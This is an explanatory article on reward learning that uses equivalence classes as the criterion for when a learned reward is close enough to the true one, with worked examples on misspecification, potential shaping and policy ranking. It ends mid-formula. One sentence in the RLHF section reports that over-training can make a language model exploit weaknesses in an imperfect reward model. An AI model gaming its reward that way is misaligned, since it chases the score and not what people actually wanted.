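# When a learned reward function is close enough to the true one: equivalence classes as the criterion

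## What is reward learning, and why is an exact match too much to ask?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm infers a reward function from evidence about what people want. A reward function assigns a number to each step of behaviour, with higher numbers for better steps. The evidence can include demonstrations, preferences between behaviours, numerical scores and ratings such as "good" or "bad" (*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, 2026). Engineers then give the inferred function to a reinforcement learning algorithm, which searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

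Some tasks come with an obvious reward function. Rawat and Rust (2026) give the example of chess in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Reward functions for household chores are harder to write. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that nobody knows how to write a suitable reward for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg as a function of a robot's sensor readings. A simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but doesn't satisfy the person who wrote the reward.

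Learning a reward function from people removes the need to write one down, but it introduces error. The learned reward will almost never equal the true reward, the function that describes what people really want, so anyone who relies on a learned reward has to decide which errors are acceptable. One precise way to decide is to sort all possible reward functions into classes and accept a learned reward if it is in the same class as the true one.

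### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, a model of an agent (a person or a program) that makes one choice after another. A driver crossing a city will serve as an illustration. The model has these parts:

- A **state** s describes the current situation, such as the junction the driver has reached. An **action** a is something the agent can do there, such as turning left.
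- The **transition function** τ gives the probability of each next state s' after action a in state s. A closed road or a missed turn can make the outcome uncertain.
- The **reward function** R(s, a, s') gives the number attached to moving from s to s' by way of a. For the driver it might be minus the minutes spent on that stretch of road.
- The **discount rate** γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1.
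- A **policy** π gives the probability of each action in each state.

A journey through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on has the return

R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The expected return J(π) is the average of this sum over all the journeys policy π might produce, weighted by their probabilities. One policy is better than another if its J is higher.

The value function V^π(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under policy π. The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards, so it equals the expected value of R(s, a, s') + γV^π(s'). The advantage, A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), measures how much better or worse action a is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. V*, Q* and A* denote the best achievable versions of these functions. An action is optimal in a state if no other action there has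 a higher Q*, and an optimal policy takes only optimal actions.

Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, under this definition, every optimal policy maximises J, but a policy can also maximise J while choosing badly in states it never reaches. They also explain why the reward should depend on the next state s'. Many researchers average over the next states and write R(s, a), which changes nothing as long as τ stays the same. If τ changes, the average changes too, and two rewards that were interchangeable may no longer be.

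### Learning from demonstrations and from comparisons

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, starts with examples of behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain them. In the city example, following the setup in the robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), an expert supplies routes and the algorithm has to recover the reward behind them.

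One widely used family of methods, which Rawat and Rust describe, treats the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as delay, distance and hills for a driver. The algorithm guesses the weights, works out how a driver with those weights would behave, and compares that driver's total for each feature with the totals in the real journeys. If real drivers accept more hills than the imagined one, the algorithm raises the weight on hills. It repeats this process until the totals match. Rawat and Rust report that a team at Google used this approach to fit a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

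Demonstrations are of little use when people can recognise good behaviour but cannot perform it. Christiano and colleagues, then at OpenAI and DeepMind, therefore asked for comparisons. A person watched two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each one to two seconds long, and said which was better. The algorithm fitted a reward function to those answers by assuming that

probability of preferring clip 1 = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)),

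where r₁ and r₂ are the total rewards of the two clips. Equal totals give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. With about an hour of such feedback Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, although it is unclear how anyone would write a reward for that by hand.

The same idea is now used to train language models. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain that the prompt serves as the state and the whole response as the action. In one of their examples, a user asks who the president of South Africa is and prefers one model's answer, Cyril Ramaphosa, to another's, Jacob Zuma. Developers fit a reward model to many such judgements and then train the language model to score well on it. Liu and colleagues warn that too much of this training can lead the language model to exploit weaknesses in an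 imperfect reward model instead of giving better answers. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for straying from the original model.

### Why the learned reward differs from the true one

Even with unlimited data, two separate problems stand in the way of an exact match.

One is ambiguity, because different rewards can produce the same data. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out, as an extreme case, that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, since every policy is optimal under it. Comparisons are ambiguous too. The formula above depends only on the difference r₁ − r₂, so adding the same amount to both totals doesn't change any predicted answer. Christiano and colleagues handled this by normalizing their learned rewards to an average of zero, a convention that the data neither support nor contradict.

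Counting unknowns shows that the problem is general. If there are 10 states with 4 actions in each, and the reward depends only on the state and the action, the reward consists of 40 numbers. A policy has only 30 free numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to one. Even a perfect record of the policy, with τ and γ known, therefore provides ten numbers too few to determine the reward. Economists infer preferences from sequences of choices in much the same way, and they encountered this problem in the 1990s. They often respond by assuming the reward of one action in every state. A study of people reading serial fiction, for instance, set the reward for giving up the story at zero. Rawat and Rust call such an assumption "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the learned reward can fit the behaviour perfectly and still be wrong.

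The other problem is misspecification. To infer a reward from behaviour, an algorithm needs a behavioural model, which is an assumed rule for what policy a person with a given reward would follow. The standard models assume that people choose optimally, apart from some noise. Skalse and Abate collect evidence that this is false. Behavioural research suggests that people do not discount the future at a constant rate, and that they respond to risk in ways that expected return doesn't capture. Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that better models reduce them. Learning from comparisons also requires a behavioural model. Christiano and colleagues, for example, assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people still make mistakes even when one clip is far better than the other.

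The two problems need different remedies. Under ambiguity, the true reward is among the candidates that fit the data, and the difficulty is choosing between them. Under misspecification, the true reward may not fit the data. For example, a driver may use a slow road purely out of habit. If we assume the driver's choices are nearly optimal, we will infer that the driver likes the road, and observing more journeys will only strengthen that inference. More accurate models help, but Skalse and Abate (2023) argue in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* that no realistic model will be completely free of error, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

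How much this matters depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between copying a person's behaviour, where a false reward is harmless if the copy is good, and finding out what the person wants, where a false reward is not harmless. Even in the second case, full accuracy may be unnecessary. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that all the rewards consistent with the data may lead to the same outcome once someone uses them.

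### An example with three actions

A small example has one state and three actions, a, b and c, each of which leads back to the same state. The true reward is 3 for a, 2 for b and 0 for c, written (3, 2, 0). The only optimal policy is to choose a every time. With γ = 0.9, this returns 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, so V* is 30. The values of Q* for the three actions are 30, 29 and 27, and the advantages are 0, −1 and −3.

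Suppose an algorithm learns (6, 4, 0) instead. Two of the three numbers are wrong, but the only effect is to double the expected return of every policy. If it learns (13, 12, 10), all three numbers are wrong, but this only adds 10 to every step, which raises the expected return of every policy by 100. Neither error changes which of two policies does better, even if the policies mix actions at random. Action a is the best choice under all three reward functions.

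In this example, the learned reward that is numerically closer to the true one is the worse choice. The distance here is the usual Euclidean, or L2, distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between entries.

| Learned reward | Distance from (3, 2, 0) | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 3, 0) | 1.4 | b |
| (6, 4, 0) | 3.6 | a |
| (13, 12, 10) | 17.3 | a |
| (300, 200, 0) | 356.9 | a |

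The nearest of the four rewards is the only one that leads to the wrong choice. The last row, which is the true reward multiplied by 100, is very far away even though it agrees with the true reward about every pair of policies. Two rewards can also be very close and rank policies in opposite orders. Multiplying the true reward by 0.01 and by −0.01 gives (0.03, 0.02, 0) and (−0.03, −0.02, 0), which are only 0.07 apart, but action c is the worst under the first and the best under the second. Skalse and Abate state the point for any reward R that does not value all policies equally. R agrees with every positive multiple of itself, however far apart the two are, while εR and −εR are opposed for every positive ε, however close they are. Skalse and Abate therefore object to an earlier analysis by Hong and colleagues, which used L2 distance to measure the error in a learned reward.

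Numerical closeness offers some protection, but how close the learned reward must be depends on the gaps between the true rewards. The true gap between a and b is 1, so a still has the highest learned reward if every entry is less than 0.5 away from its true value. If the true reward were (0.03, 0.02, 0), that margin would shrink to 0.005, and someone learning the reward does not know the gaps in advance.

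### Equivalence relations and partitions

A criterion that ignores harmless differences can be built from an equivalence relation, which specifies when two things count as the same for some purpose. For example, "is in the same town as" is an equivalence relation between addresses because it has the three required properties. Every address is in the same town as itself. If one address is in the same town as a second, the second is in the same town as the first. And if the second is also in the same town as a third, then the first is in the same town as the third. Ordinary nearness, such as "is within ten kilometres of", is not an equivalence relation because it lacks the third property. Two addresses can both be within ten kilometres of a third but more than ten kilometres from each other.

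An equivalence relation sorts things into classes so that each thing belongs to exactly one class. Here the things are addresses and the classes are towns. Such a division is called a partition, and each partition corresponds to exactly one equivalence relation. A partition P is finer than Q, and Q is coarser than P, if any two things that share a class in P also share one in Q. Sorting addresses by town is finer than sorting them by country, as long as no town straddles a border. Some partitions can't be compared this way. For example, sorting by town is neither finer nor coarser than sorting by the surname on the door.

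Reward functions can be partitioned in the same way. In the three-action example, one partition puts two rewards in the same class when they have the same best action, or actions if there is a tie. Then (3, 2, 0), (6, 4, 0), (13, 12, 10) and (300, 200, 0) share a class, and (2, 3, 0) is in another. The finest partition gives each reward its own class, so using it as the criterion requires an exact match. The coarsest puts every reward in a single class, which would make any learned reward acceptable, including one that makes c the best action.

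## How does a partition define a close enough reward?

A learned reward counts as close enough to the true reward if both are in the same class of a chosen partition P. This criterion comes from Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper on misspecification. They published a longer treatment in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in July 2026.

Skalse and Abate leave the choice of P open. They mostly work with two partitions. One groups rewards that have the same optimal policies, and the other groups rewards that rank all policies in the same order. If the learned reward has a single known use, they suggest grouping the rewards that give the same result in that use.

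### From utilities to rewards

The idea that a numerical function matters only up to its equivalence class is older than reinforcement learning. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences between gambles obey four axioms, there is a utility function that gives every outcome a number such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) restates the theorem and notes that the utility function is unique only up to positive scaling and a shift.

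For example, let an apple have utility 10, a banana 4 and chocolate 0. An even chance of the apple or the chocolate is worth 5, so someone with this utility function prefers the gamble to the banana. Doubling every number and adding 7 gives 27, 15 and 7. The gamble is now worth 17, still more than the banana, and the new utility function is in the same class as the original. Taking square roots of the original numbers instead gives about 3.2, 2 and 0. This keeps the three foods in order but makes the gamble worth only 1.6, less than the banana, so the resulting function is in a different class.

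Similarly, if people choose nearly optimally, with noise of a standard kind, their behaviour determines the reward function only up to an adjustment built from a function of the state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits this result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and Cao and colleagues (2021).

When many rewards fit the data, the usual response is to add assumptions until only one is left, as economists do when they fix the reward of one action. Skalse and colleagues instead described all the rewards that the data leave open, then asked whether the differences among them matter for the intended use. They did this with the invariance partition, which groups rewards together if a given computation produces the same output from each of them. Skalse and Abate adopted this tool, let P be any partition of the rewards, and allowed for the behavioural model being wrong.

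### Data as a function of the reward

We can treat a data source as a function f that takes a reward and returns the data a person with that reward would produce. The output might be a policy, a ranking of journeys or a probability distribution over answers. An algorithm that knows f receives f(true reward) and settles on some reward for which

f(learned reward) = f(true reward).

This describes the limit of unlimited data. With a small sample there is ordinary statistical error as well.

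If f gives the same output for two rewards, nobody can tell them apart from the data. Grouping such rewards produces a partition called the ambiguity of f, written Am(f). In the earlier example with one state and three actions, suppose the person picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(reward). The true reward (3, 2, 0) then gives probabilities of 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that, under this kind of model, the logarithm of the policy is also a reward that explains the behaviour. Here the logarithms are −0.35, −1.35 and −3.35, which is the true reward with 3.35 subtracted from every entry. Both rewards are in the same class of Am(f), along with every reward that differs from them by a constant.

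The data suffice for P if Am(f) is at least as fine as P, written Am(f) ≼ P. Every reward that fits the data is then in the same class of P as the true one, so the algorithm can pick any of them.

Skalse and Abate prove that giving the algorithm a rule for choosing among the candidates, such as a preference for simple rewards, doesn't weaken this requirement. Suppose R₁ and R₂ produce the same data but are in different classes of P. Under any rule, the algorithm gives the same answer whether the true reward is R₁ or R₂. That answer can't be in the same class as both, so it is wrong for at least one of them. The proof relies on the guarantee having to hold for every possible true reward, including ones that nobody would expect a person to have.

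Processing the data doesn't remove ambiguity either. If two rewards lead to the same policy, they also lead to the same average speed, the same favourite roads and the same value of anything else computed from the policy.

Skalse and colleagues apply the same notation to what people do with a learned reward. If g is the result to be computed, Am(g) groups the rewards that are interchangeable for that purpose. Data from f are good enough for computing g if Am(f) ≼ Am(g). A single ordering of data sources and uses therefore shows which sources suffice for which uses.

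The following toy case has only four possible rewards, again for actions a, b and c, and P groups them by their best action. One class contains (6, 4, 0) and (3, 2, 0), where a is best, and the other contains (2, 3, 0) and (4, 6, 0), where b is best. The data are a single number, the percentage of times the person picks a when choosing between a and b. The table shows four behavioural models and the percentage each one predicts.

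| Behavioural model | (6, 4, 0) | (3, 2, 0) | (2, 3, 0) | (4, 6, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded: stronger preferences give steadier choices | 90% | 60% | 40% | 10% |
| Hesitant: people waver more when more is at stake | 60% | 90% | 10% | 40% |
| Two-level: only the identity of the better action matters | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Blurred: weak preferences don't show | 90% | 50% | 50% | 10% |

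The graded and hesitant models have no ambiguity, since each reward gives a different percentage. The ambiguity of the two-level model is exactly P. All three models suffice for P if they are correct. The blurred model doesn't, because it gives 50% for both (3, 2, 0) and (2, 3, 0), which have different best actions.

### When the behavioural model is wrong

Now suppose that the algorithm assumes f but a different process g really produced the data. The algorithm settles on a reward for which

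f(learned reward) = g(true reward).

Skalse and Abate call f P-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold.

1. **Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), R₁ and R₂ share a class in P.** Here R₂ is the true reward and R₁ is a reward that the algorithm might infer from the data. This condition is the guarantee itself.
2. **Every possible output of g is also a possible output of f.** Otherwise the algorithm could receive data that are impossible under its own assumptions, and what it would do then depends on its programming. An algorithm that assumes a fixed action in every state, for instance, has no defined response to someone who varies.
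3. **Am(f) ≼ P.** The algorithm must find the right class when its model is correct. This excludes models that succeed only by luck.
4. **f and g are different.** If they were the same, there would be no misspecification. Without this condition, setting f = g reduces the whole definition to Am(f) ≼ P.

Suppose the algorithm assumes the graded model but people are actually hesitant. Someone whose true reward is (6, 4, 0) picks action a 60% of the time, and the algorithm infers (3, 2, 0), which is wrong but in the same class as the true reward. The same holds for the other three rewards, so the graded model is P-robust to the hesitant one. It would not be P-robust to a process where someone with reward (3, 2, 0) picks action a only 40% of the time, perhaps from an old habit of choosing b, because the algorithm would then infer (2, 3, 0), which has a different best action.

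The second condition matters if the algorithm assumes the two-level model but people actually follow the graded one. A reading of 60% then fits none of the four rewards, though in practice a programmer might round it to 90% and get the right class. Skalse and Abate accept that some algorithms may not need the condition, but include it so that their results apply to all algorithms.

The third condition is less obvious, and Skalse and Abate defend it with a four-reward example of the same form as this one. Suppose the algorithm assumes the blurred model while people follow the two-level model. Every reading is then 90% or 10%, from which the algorithm infers (6, 4, 0) or (4, 6, 0), and it always gets the class right. But it does so only because people never produce a reading of 50%, the one reading the blurred model can't resolve. Relying on this would require knowing in advance that people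 never produce that reading, and anyone who knew that could have chosen a better model.

The definition also requires f and g to return a single output for each reward. That is awkward if several policies are optimal and a person could follow any of them. Skalse and Abate suggest requiring f to be robust to every tie-breaking rule the person might use.

### How much error a model tolerates

Skalse and Abate derive several general facts from these conditions, and the proofs are short.

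**If the right model can't recover the reward's class in P from the data, a wrong model can't either.** In symbols, if f is P-robust to g, then Am(g) ≼ P. Suppose two rewards R₁ and R₂ produce the same data under g. By the second condition, some reward R₃ produces those data under f. By the first condition, R₃ is in the same class as R₁ and also as R₂. Classes don't overlap, so R₁ and R₂ are in the same class.

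**Robustness is symmetric if f and g have the same range of outputs.** Suppose f is P-robust to g. Swapping f and g doesn't change the first and fourth conditions, and the second still holds because the ranges are equal. The third becomes Am(g) ≼ P, which we have just proved. So an algorithm that assumes the hesitant model will also find the right class if people actually follow the graded model. The graded model is also robust to the two-level model, but the reverse is false because the two-level model never predicts 60% or 40%.

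**Tolerated errors are equivalent to harmless changes of reward.** Let Am(f) ≼ P. Then f is P-robust to a different process g exactly when g(R) = f(t(R)) for some rule t that replaces each reward with one from the same class of P. In other words, people must behave just as f predicts for someone with a slightly different but equivalent reward. The proof has two directions:

- Suppose f is P-robust to g. For any reward R, the second condition says that some reward produces the data g(R) under f. Let t(R) be one such reward. By the first condition, it shares a class with R.
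- Suppose instead that g(R) = f(t(R)) for a rule t of this kind. Every output of g is then an output of f. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then f(R₁) = f(t(R₂)), and because Am(f) ≼ P, R₁ shares a class with t(R₂). Since t(R₂) shares a class with R₂, so does R₁.

The hesitant model, for example, is the graded model applied after swapping (6, 4, 0) with (3, 2, 0) and (2, 3, 0) with (4, 6, 0). This result is the most useful because it turns a question about human behaviour into one about reward functions. Once we know every change of reward that stays within P, we can list every error that a given model tolerates.

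**A model f that suffices for P tolerates no process other than itself exactly when Am(f) = P.** If Am(f) = P, replacing a reward with another from the same class never changes the output of f, so the result above yields only f itself. If Am(f) is strictly finer than P, some class of P contains two rewards with different outputs under f, and swapping them gives a different process that f tolerates.

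In the toy case, we can count how many errors each model tolerates. There are 256 ways to assign one of the four percentages 90, 60, 40 and 10 to each of the four rewards. An algorithm that assumes the graded model will find the right class as long as both rewards in the first class lead to 90% or 60%, and both in the second lead to 40% or 10%. Sixteen assignments meet this condition, including the graded model itself, so the graded model tolerates 15 of the 255 alternatives. The two-level model tolerates none of the 15 alternatives that use only its own two percentages. A model in between, which predicts 90%, 90%, 40% and 10%, tolerates 3 of the 80 alternatives that use only its own three.

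These counts and the general result both suggest that less ambiguous models are more robust, contrary to Skalse and Abate's comment that they should be less robust. A model that separates rewards within a class of P makes distinctions that P ignores, so errors confined to those distinctions still leave the learned reward in the correct class.

Processing the data doesn't create robustness either. If f isn't robust to g, and f can produce every output of g, then computing the same summary from both won't make it robust, because any two rewards that the algorithm confused before will still produce matching data. Rounding 60% to 90% helped the two-level model only because that model could never produce 60%.

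### Is there a true reward at all?

The criterion compares the learned reward with a true one, so it assumes that some reward function describes what the person wants. This is a substantial assumption, because everything the person cares about must then be expressible as an expected discounted sum of single-step rewards.

Bowling and colleagues worked out what this requires. They start from a person's preferences between histories, which are records of everything an agent observed and did, and between gambles over histories. The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are:

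- **Completeness.** Of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** Preferences don't run in circles.
- **Independence.** Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

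These axioms guarantee a utility u for each whole history. One could call the increase in utility at each step its reward, but that reward might depend on everything that happened before. To get a reward that depends on the current step alone, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom. It states that putting the same step t in front of two histories A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor γ(t):

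u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)].

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) proves that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when each step t has a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) such that u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A). The discount can vary from step to step, whereas the standard model uses one constant rate. The paper also derives a further condition under which rewards add up, and warns that if users of inverse reinforcement learning aren't sure the axioms hold, a reward function may describe a person poorly.

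Reward functions may not be able to express every goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that a reward function can't represent goals that a person can't compare or can't measure on a common scale. Someone may have no view on whether justice matters more than mercy, which is different from thinking they matter equally. Others may put safety strictly first and consider cost only to break ties, which violates continuity because no saving would make up for even a tiny loss of safety. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops a theory for such ranked goals. According to *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), earlier researchers tried several definitions of a task and, for each definition, found an instance that no step-by-step reward captures.

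The people who proposed the criterion have raised the objection too. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines, for three families of goals, when a single reward can rank all policies as the goal does.

A single reward can express a goal with several objectives only if the goal amounts to a weighted sum of them. This resembles John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about combining individuals' utilities. Imagine a helper who serves one of two people at each step, giving that person a reward of 1, and whose goal is to maximize the lower of their two expected totals. With γ = 0.9, always serving the first person gives totals of 10 and 0, and always serving the second gives 0 and 10. Choosing between these two policies at random gives each person an expected total of 5, so the goal ranks the random policy above both of the others. But under any single reward, the random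 policy's expected return is the average of the other two, so it can't be higher than both.

**Attitudes to risk.** Many people would rather have 5 for certain than an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. Economists model this by applying a curve such as a square root or logarithm to the total. Skalse and Abate prove that no reward function reproduces such a curve over all conceivable journeys if γ is at least 0.5. If two rewards put all journeys in the same order, one return must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already collected, and the current state may not record that. A reward can reproduce the curve in some environments, such as those where only one route leads to each state, so the state reveals what the agent has collected. But constructing that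 reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and it wouldn't work elsewhere.

An instruction such as "always be able to return to the start" concerns what the agent could do, so the agent can satisfy it without ever going back. Skalse and Abate call such goals modal. In any one environment, an ordinary reward can express a modal goal, for example by penalising every state from which the agent can't return. No single reward can express the goal in every environment, unless the goal doesn't really depend on the environment.

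Skalse and Abate conclude that most reward-learning algorithms are misspecified in many situations, because they fit an ordinary reward function to people whose goals may not have one. How far the criterion still applies to such goals depends on the choice of P. If the agent only needs to follow a particular policy, and that policy always takes the same action in the same state, then a suitable reward always exists, such as +1 for the action the policy takes and −1 for any other. The partition by optimal policies therefore still has a class to aim for. But that reward does not capture which of two imperfect policies is better, and Skalse and Abate argue that this is what usually matters, because algorithms rarely find an optimal policy in a complex environment. For a modal goal, the partition by policy ranking also has a class to aim for, as long as the environment stays the same.

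If no reward function ranks policies as the person does, the requirement to match the true reward's ranking has no meaning as stated. But the proofs above don't depend on the objects being reward functions, so they would also work for a larger set that includes goals like the helper's, as long as the algorithm searches that larger set too. Negative results carry over, because two ordinary rewards from different classes that produce the same data still do so after we add more goals. Positive results may fail, because a new goal can produce the same data as an ordinary reward.

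For example, the helper serves each person half the time at random, but we would also expect this from someone who gets a reward of 1 for serving either person and doesn't care which. An algorithm that considers only ordinary rewards could infer this reward. Every policy is optimal under it, including one that always serves the first person and never the second.

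## Which rewards rank policies alike, and which only share the best policies?

Two rewards share a class of the policy-order partition, ORD, if they rank all policies, including those that choose at random, in the same order of expected return. They share a class of the optimal-policy partition, OPT, if they have the same optimal policies. Nobody can check either condition policy by policy, because there are infinitely many policies. Skalse and colleagues solved this problem for OPT by describing every change to a reward that keeps its optimal policies. They left the question open for ORD, and Skalse and Abate later answered it.

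### A driver and a drawbridge

A small environment illustrates both answers. A driver is either at home or in town, and in each place can stay or drive. The road into town crosses a drawbridge. Half the time the bridge is down and the driver reaches town. Otherwise it is raised and the driver ends up back home. The road out of town is always clear. The true reward is as follows.

| State and action | Next state | Probability | Reward |
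|---|---|---|---|
| Home, stay | Home | 1 | 0 |
| Home, drive | Town | ½ | 1 |
| Home, drive | Home | ½ | 0 |
| Town, stay | Town | 1 | 2 |
| Town, drive | Home | 1 | 0 |

Let γ be 0.5 and let the driver start at home. Staying home forever returns 0. Settling in town, which means driving until the bridge is open and then staying, has an expected return of 2. Shuttling, which means driving at every step, has an expected return of 0.8.

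A driver who settles collects 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 once in town. Setting off from home earns 0.5 on average and leads to town half the time, so the value v of settling, starting from home, satisfies v = 0.5 + 0.5(½ × 4 + ½ × v), which gives v = 2.

### Three changes that keep the ranking

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. If we triple the rewards in the table, the expected returns of staying home, settling and shuttling become 0, 6 and 2.4. Every policy's expected return triples, so the ranking stays the same. The number has to be positive because multiplying by −1 would reverse the ranking and multiplying by 0 would make every policy tie.

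Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999 to give a learning program extra rewards along the way without changing which behaviour is best. It uses a potential Φ, which can assign any number to each state, and adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s'. If Φ is 0 at home and 4 in town, moving from home to town adds 4γ to the reward, and moving back subtracts 4.

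| Move | Old reward | Added | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Home to town | 1 | 0.5 × 4 − 0 = 2 | 3 |
| Town to town | 2 | 0.5 × 4 − 4 = −2 | 0 |
| Town to home | 0 | 0.5 × 0 − 4 = −4 | −4 |

The new reward is positive when the driver arrives in town, zero for being there, and negative for leaving. The expected returns of the three policies are still 0, 2 and 0.8.

This happens because the added terms cancel along any journey. Their discounted sum is

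(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, and the same happens for later states. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left, and γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks towards zero as n grows. Shaping therefore lowers the return of every journey by Φ(s₀), whatever the driver does along the way. Here Φ is 0 at home, so journeys from home keep their returns, while every journey from town loses 4. If journeys can end, Φ must be 0 in the final states, or the leftover term would depend on where the journey ended.

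Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of shaping, with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state. Skalse and Farrugia-Roberts also proved a converse, which appears in Skalse's doctoral thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025). If the returns under two rewards differ by the same amount on every conceivable journey from some state, the rewards differ by shaping. Scaling and shaping together therefore multiply a journey's return by a positive number and add a constant, which is the same change that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem permits for a utility function.

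Skalse and colleagues introduced successor redistribution, which works here because the driver chooses whether to set off but not whether the bridge is open. Setting off earns 1 if the driver gets through and 0 if not, for an average of 0.5. We can swap these numbers, so that the driver earns 1 for being turned back and 0 for reaching town, or even replace them with −9 and 10. The average stays 0.5, and only the average reward of each action affects the expected return, so every policy keeps exactly the same expected return.

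Which redistributions are allowed depends on the probabilities. If the bridge were open 90% of the time, adding 1 to the reward for getting through would require subtracting 9 from the reward for being turned back. Rewards for impossible moves, such as staying at home and ending up in town, can take any value. Redistribution changes the returns of individual journeys, which might matter to someone who dislikes risk, but J is an average and stays the same.

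These changes can be combined in any order. For example, shaping the reward with Φ and then tripling it gives the same result as tripling it first and then shaping it with 3Φ.

### Nothing else keeps the ranking

Skalse and Abate prove that **two rewards rank all policies in the same order in a given environment exactly when some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and successor redistribution turns one into the other.** The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, and that every state is reachable from the start under some policy.

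Each change turns J into aJ + b for some constants a > 0 and b, so it preserves the ranking of policies, which proves half of the result. The other half is to show that any two rewards that rank policies alike are related by these changes.

**Separate the policy from the reward.** Let d(s, a) be the discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, where a visit at step t counts as γᵗ. Let R̄(s, a) be the expected reward of that action. Then

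J(π) = the sum of d(s, a) × R̄(s, a) over all states and actions.

J is the dot product of the visit counts and the expected rewards. The counts depend on the policy and the environment but not on the reward.

| | Home, stay | Home, drive | Town, stay | Town, drive | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | |
| Visits: stay home | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Visits: settle in town | 0 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2 |
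| Visits: shuttle | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The visits in each row add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 2.

**The counts can't all vary independently.** There are |S||A| of them, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions, but the visits to each state have to match the arrivals there. This gives one equation per state and leaves at most |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. A policy also has |S|(|A| − 1) free probabilities, and if it takes every action at least some of the time, we can recover it from its counts by dividing d(s, a) by the total visits to s. Two different policies of this kind therefore have different counts. By a theorem from topology called invariance of domain, the counts then fill a region with the full |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. The example has two dimensions.

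Within this region, J is a weighted sum of the counts, so policies with equal J form parallel slices. If two rewards rank all policies alike, they have the same slices in the same order. For weighted sums, this is possible only if J₂ = aJ₁ + b for some positive a.

After we scale R₁ by a, its expected rewards can differ from those of R₂ only in ways that shift every policy's J by the same amount b. The expected rewards have |S||A| dimensions and the counts fill |S|(|A| − 1) of them, so such differences have |S| dimensions. Shaping supplies all |S| of them, one for each state's potential, so every such difference is a case of shaping. After we apply that shaping, the two reward functions give every action the same expected reward, and any remaining difference is successor redistribution by definition.

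The argument needs randomised policies to fill the region. If driving out of town earns −1 instead of 0, the expected returns of staying home, settling and shuttling become 0, 2 and 0.4, which is the same order as before. But a policy that sets off from home only a quarter of the time, and stays in town once it gets there, has an expected return of 0.67 under both rewards. That is worse than shuttling under the old reward (0.8) and better than shuttling under the new one (0.4). The two rewards are therefore in different ORD classes, which comparing only the three original policies would not show.

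### The cost of a mistake

One choice of potential makes the theorem easier to apply. If Φ is V*, the best achievable expected return from each state, shaping turns the expected reward of an action into

R̄(s, a) + γ × (expected V* of the next state) − V*(s),

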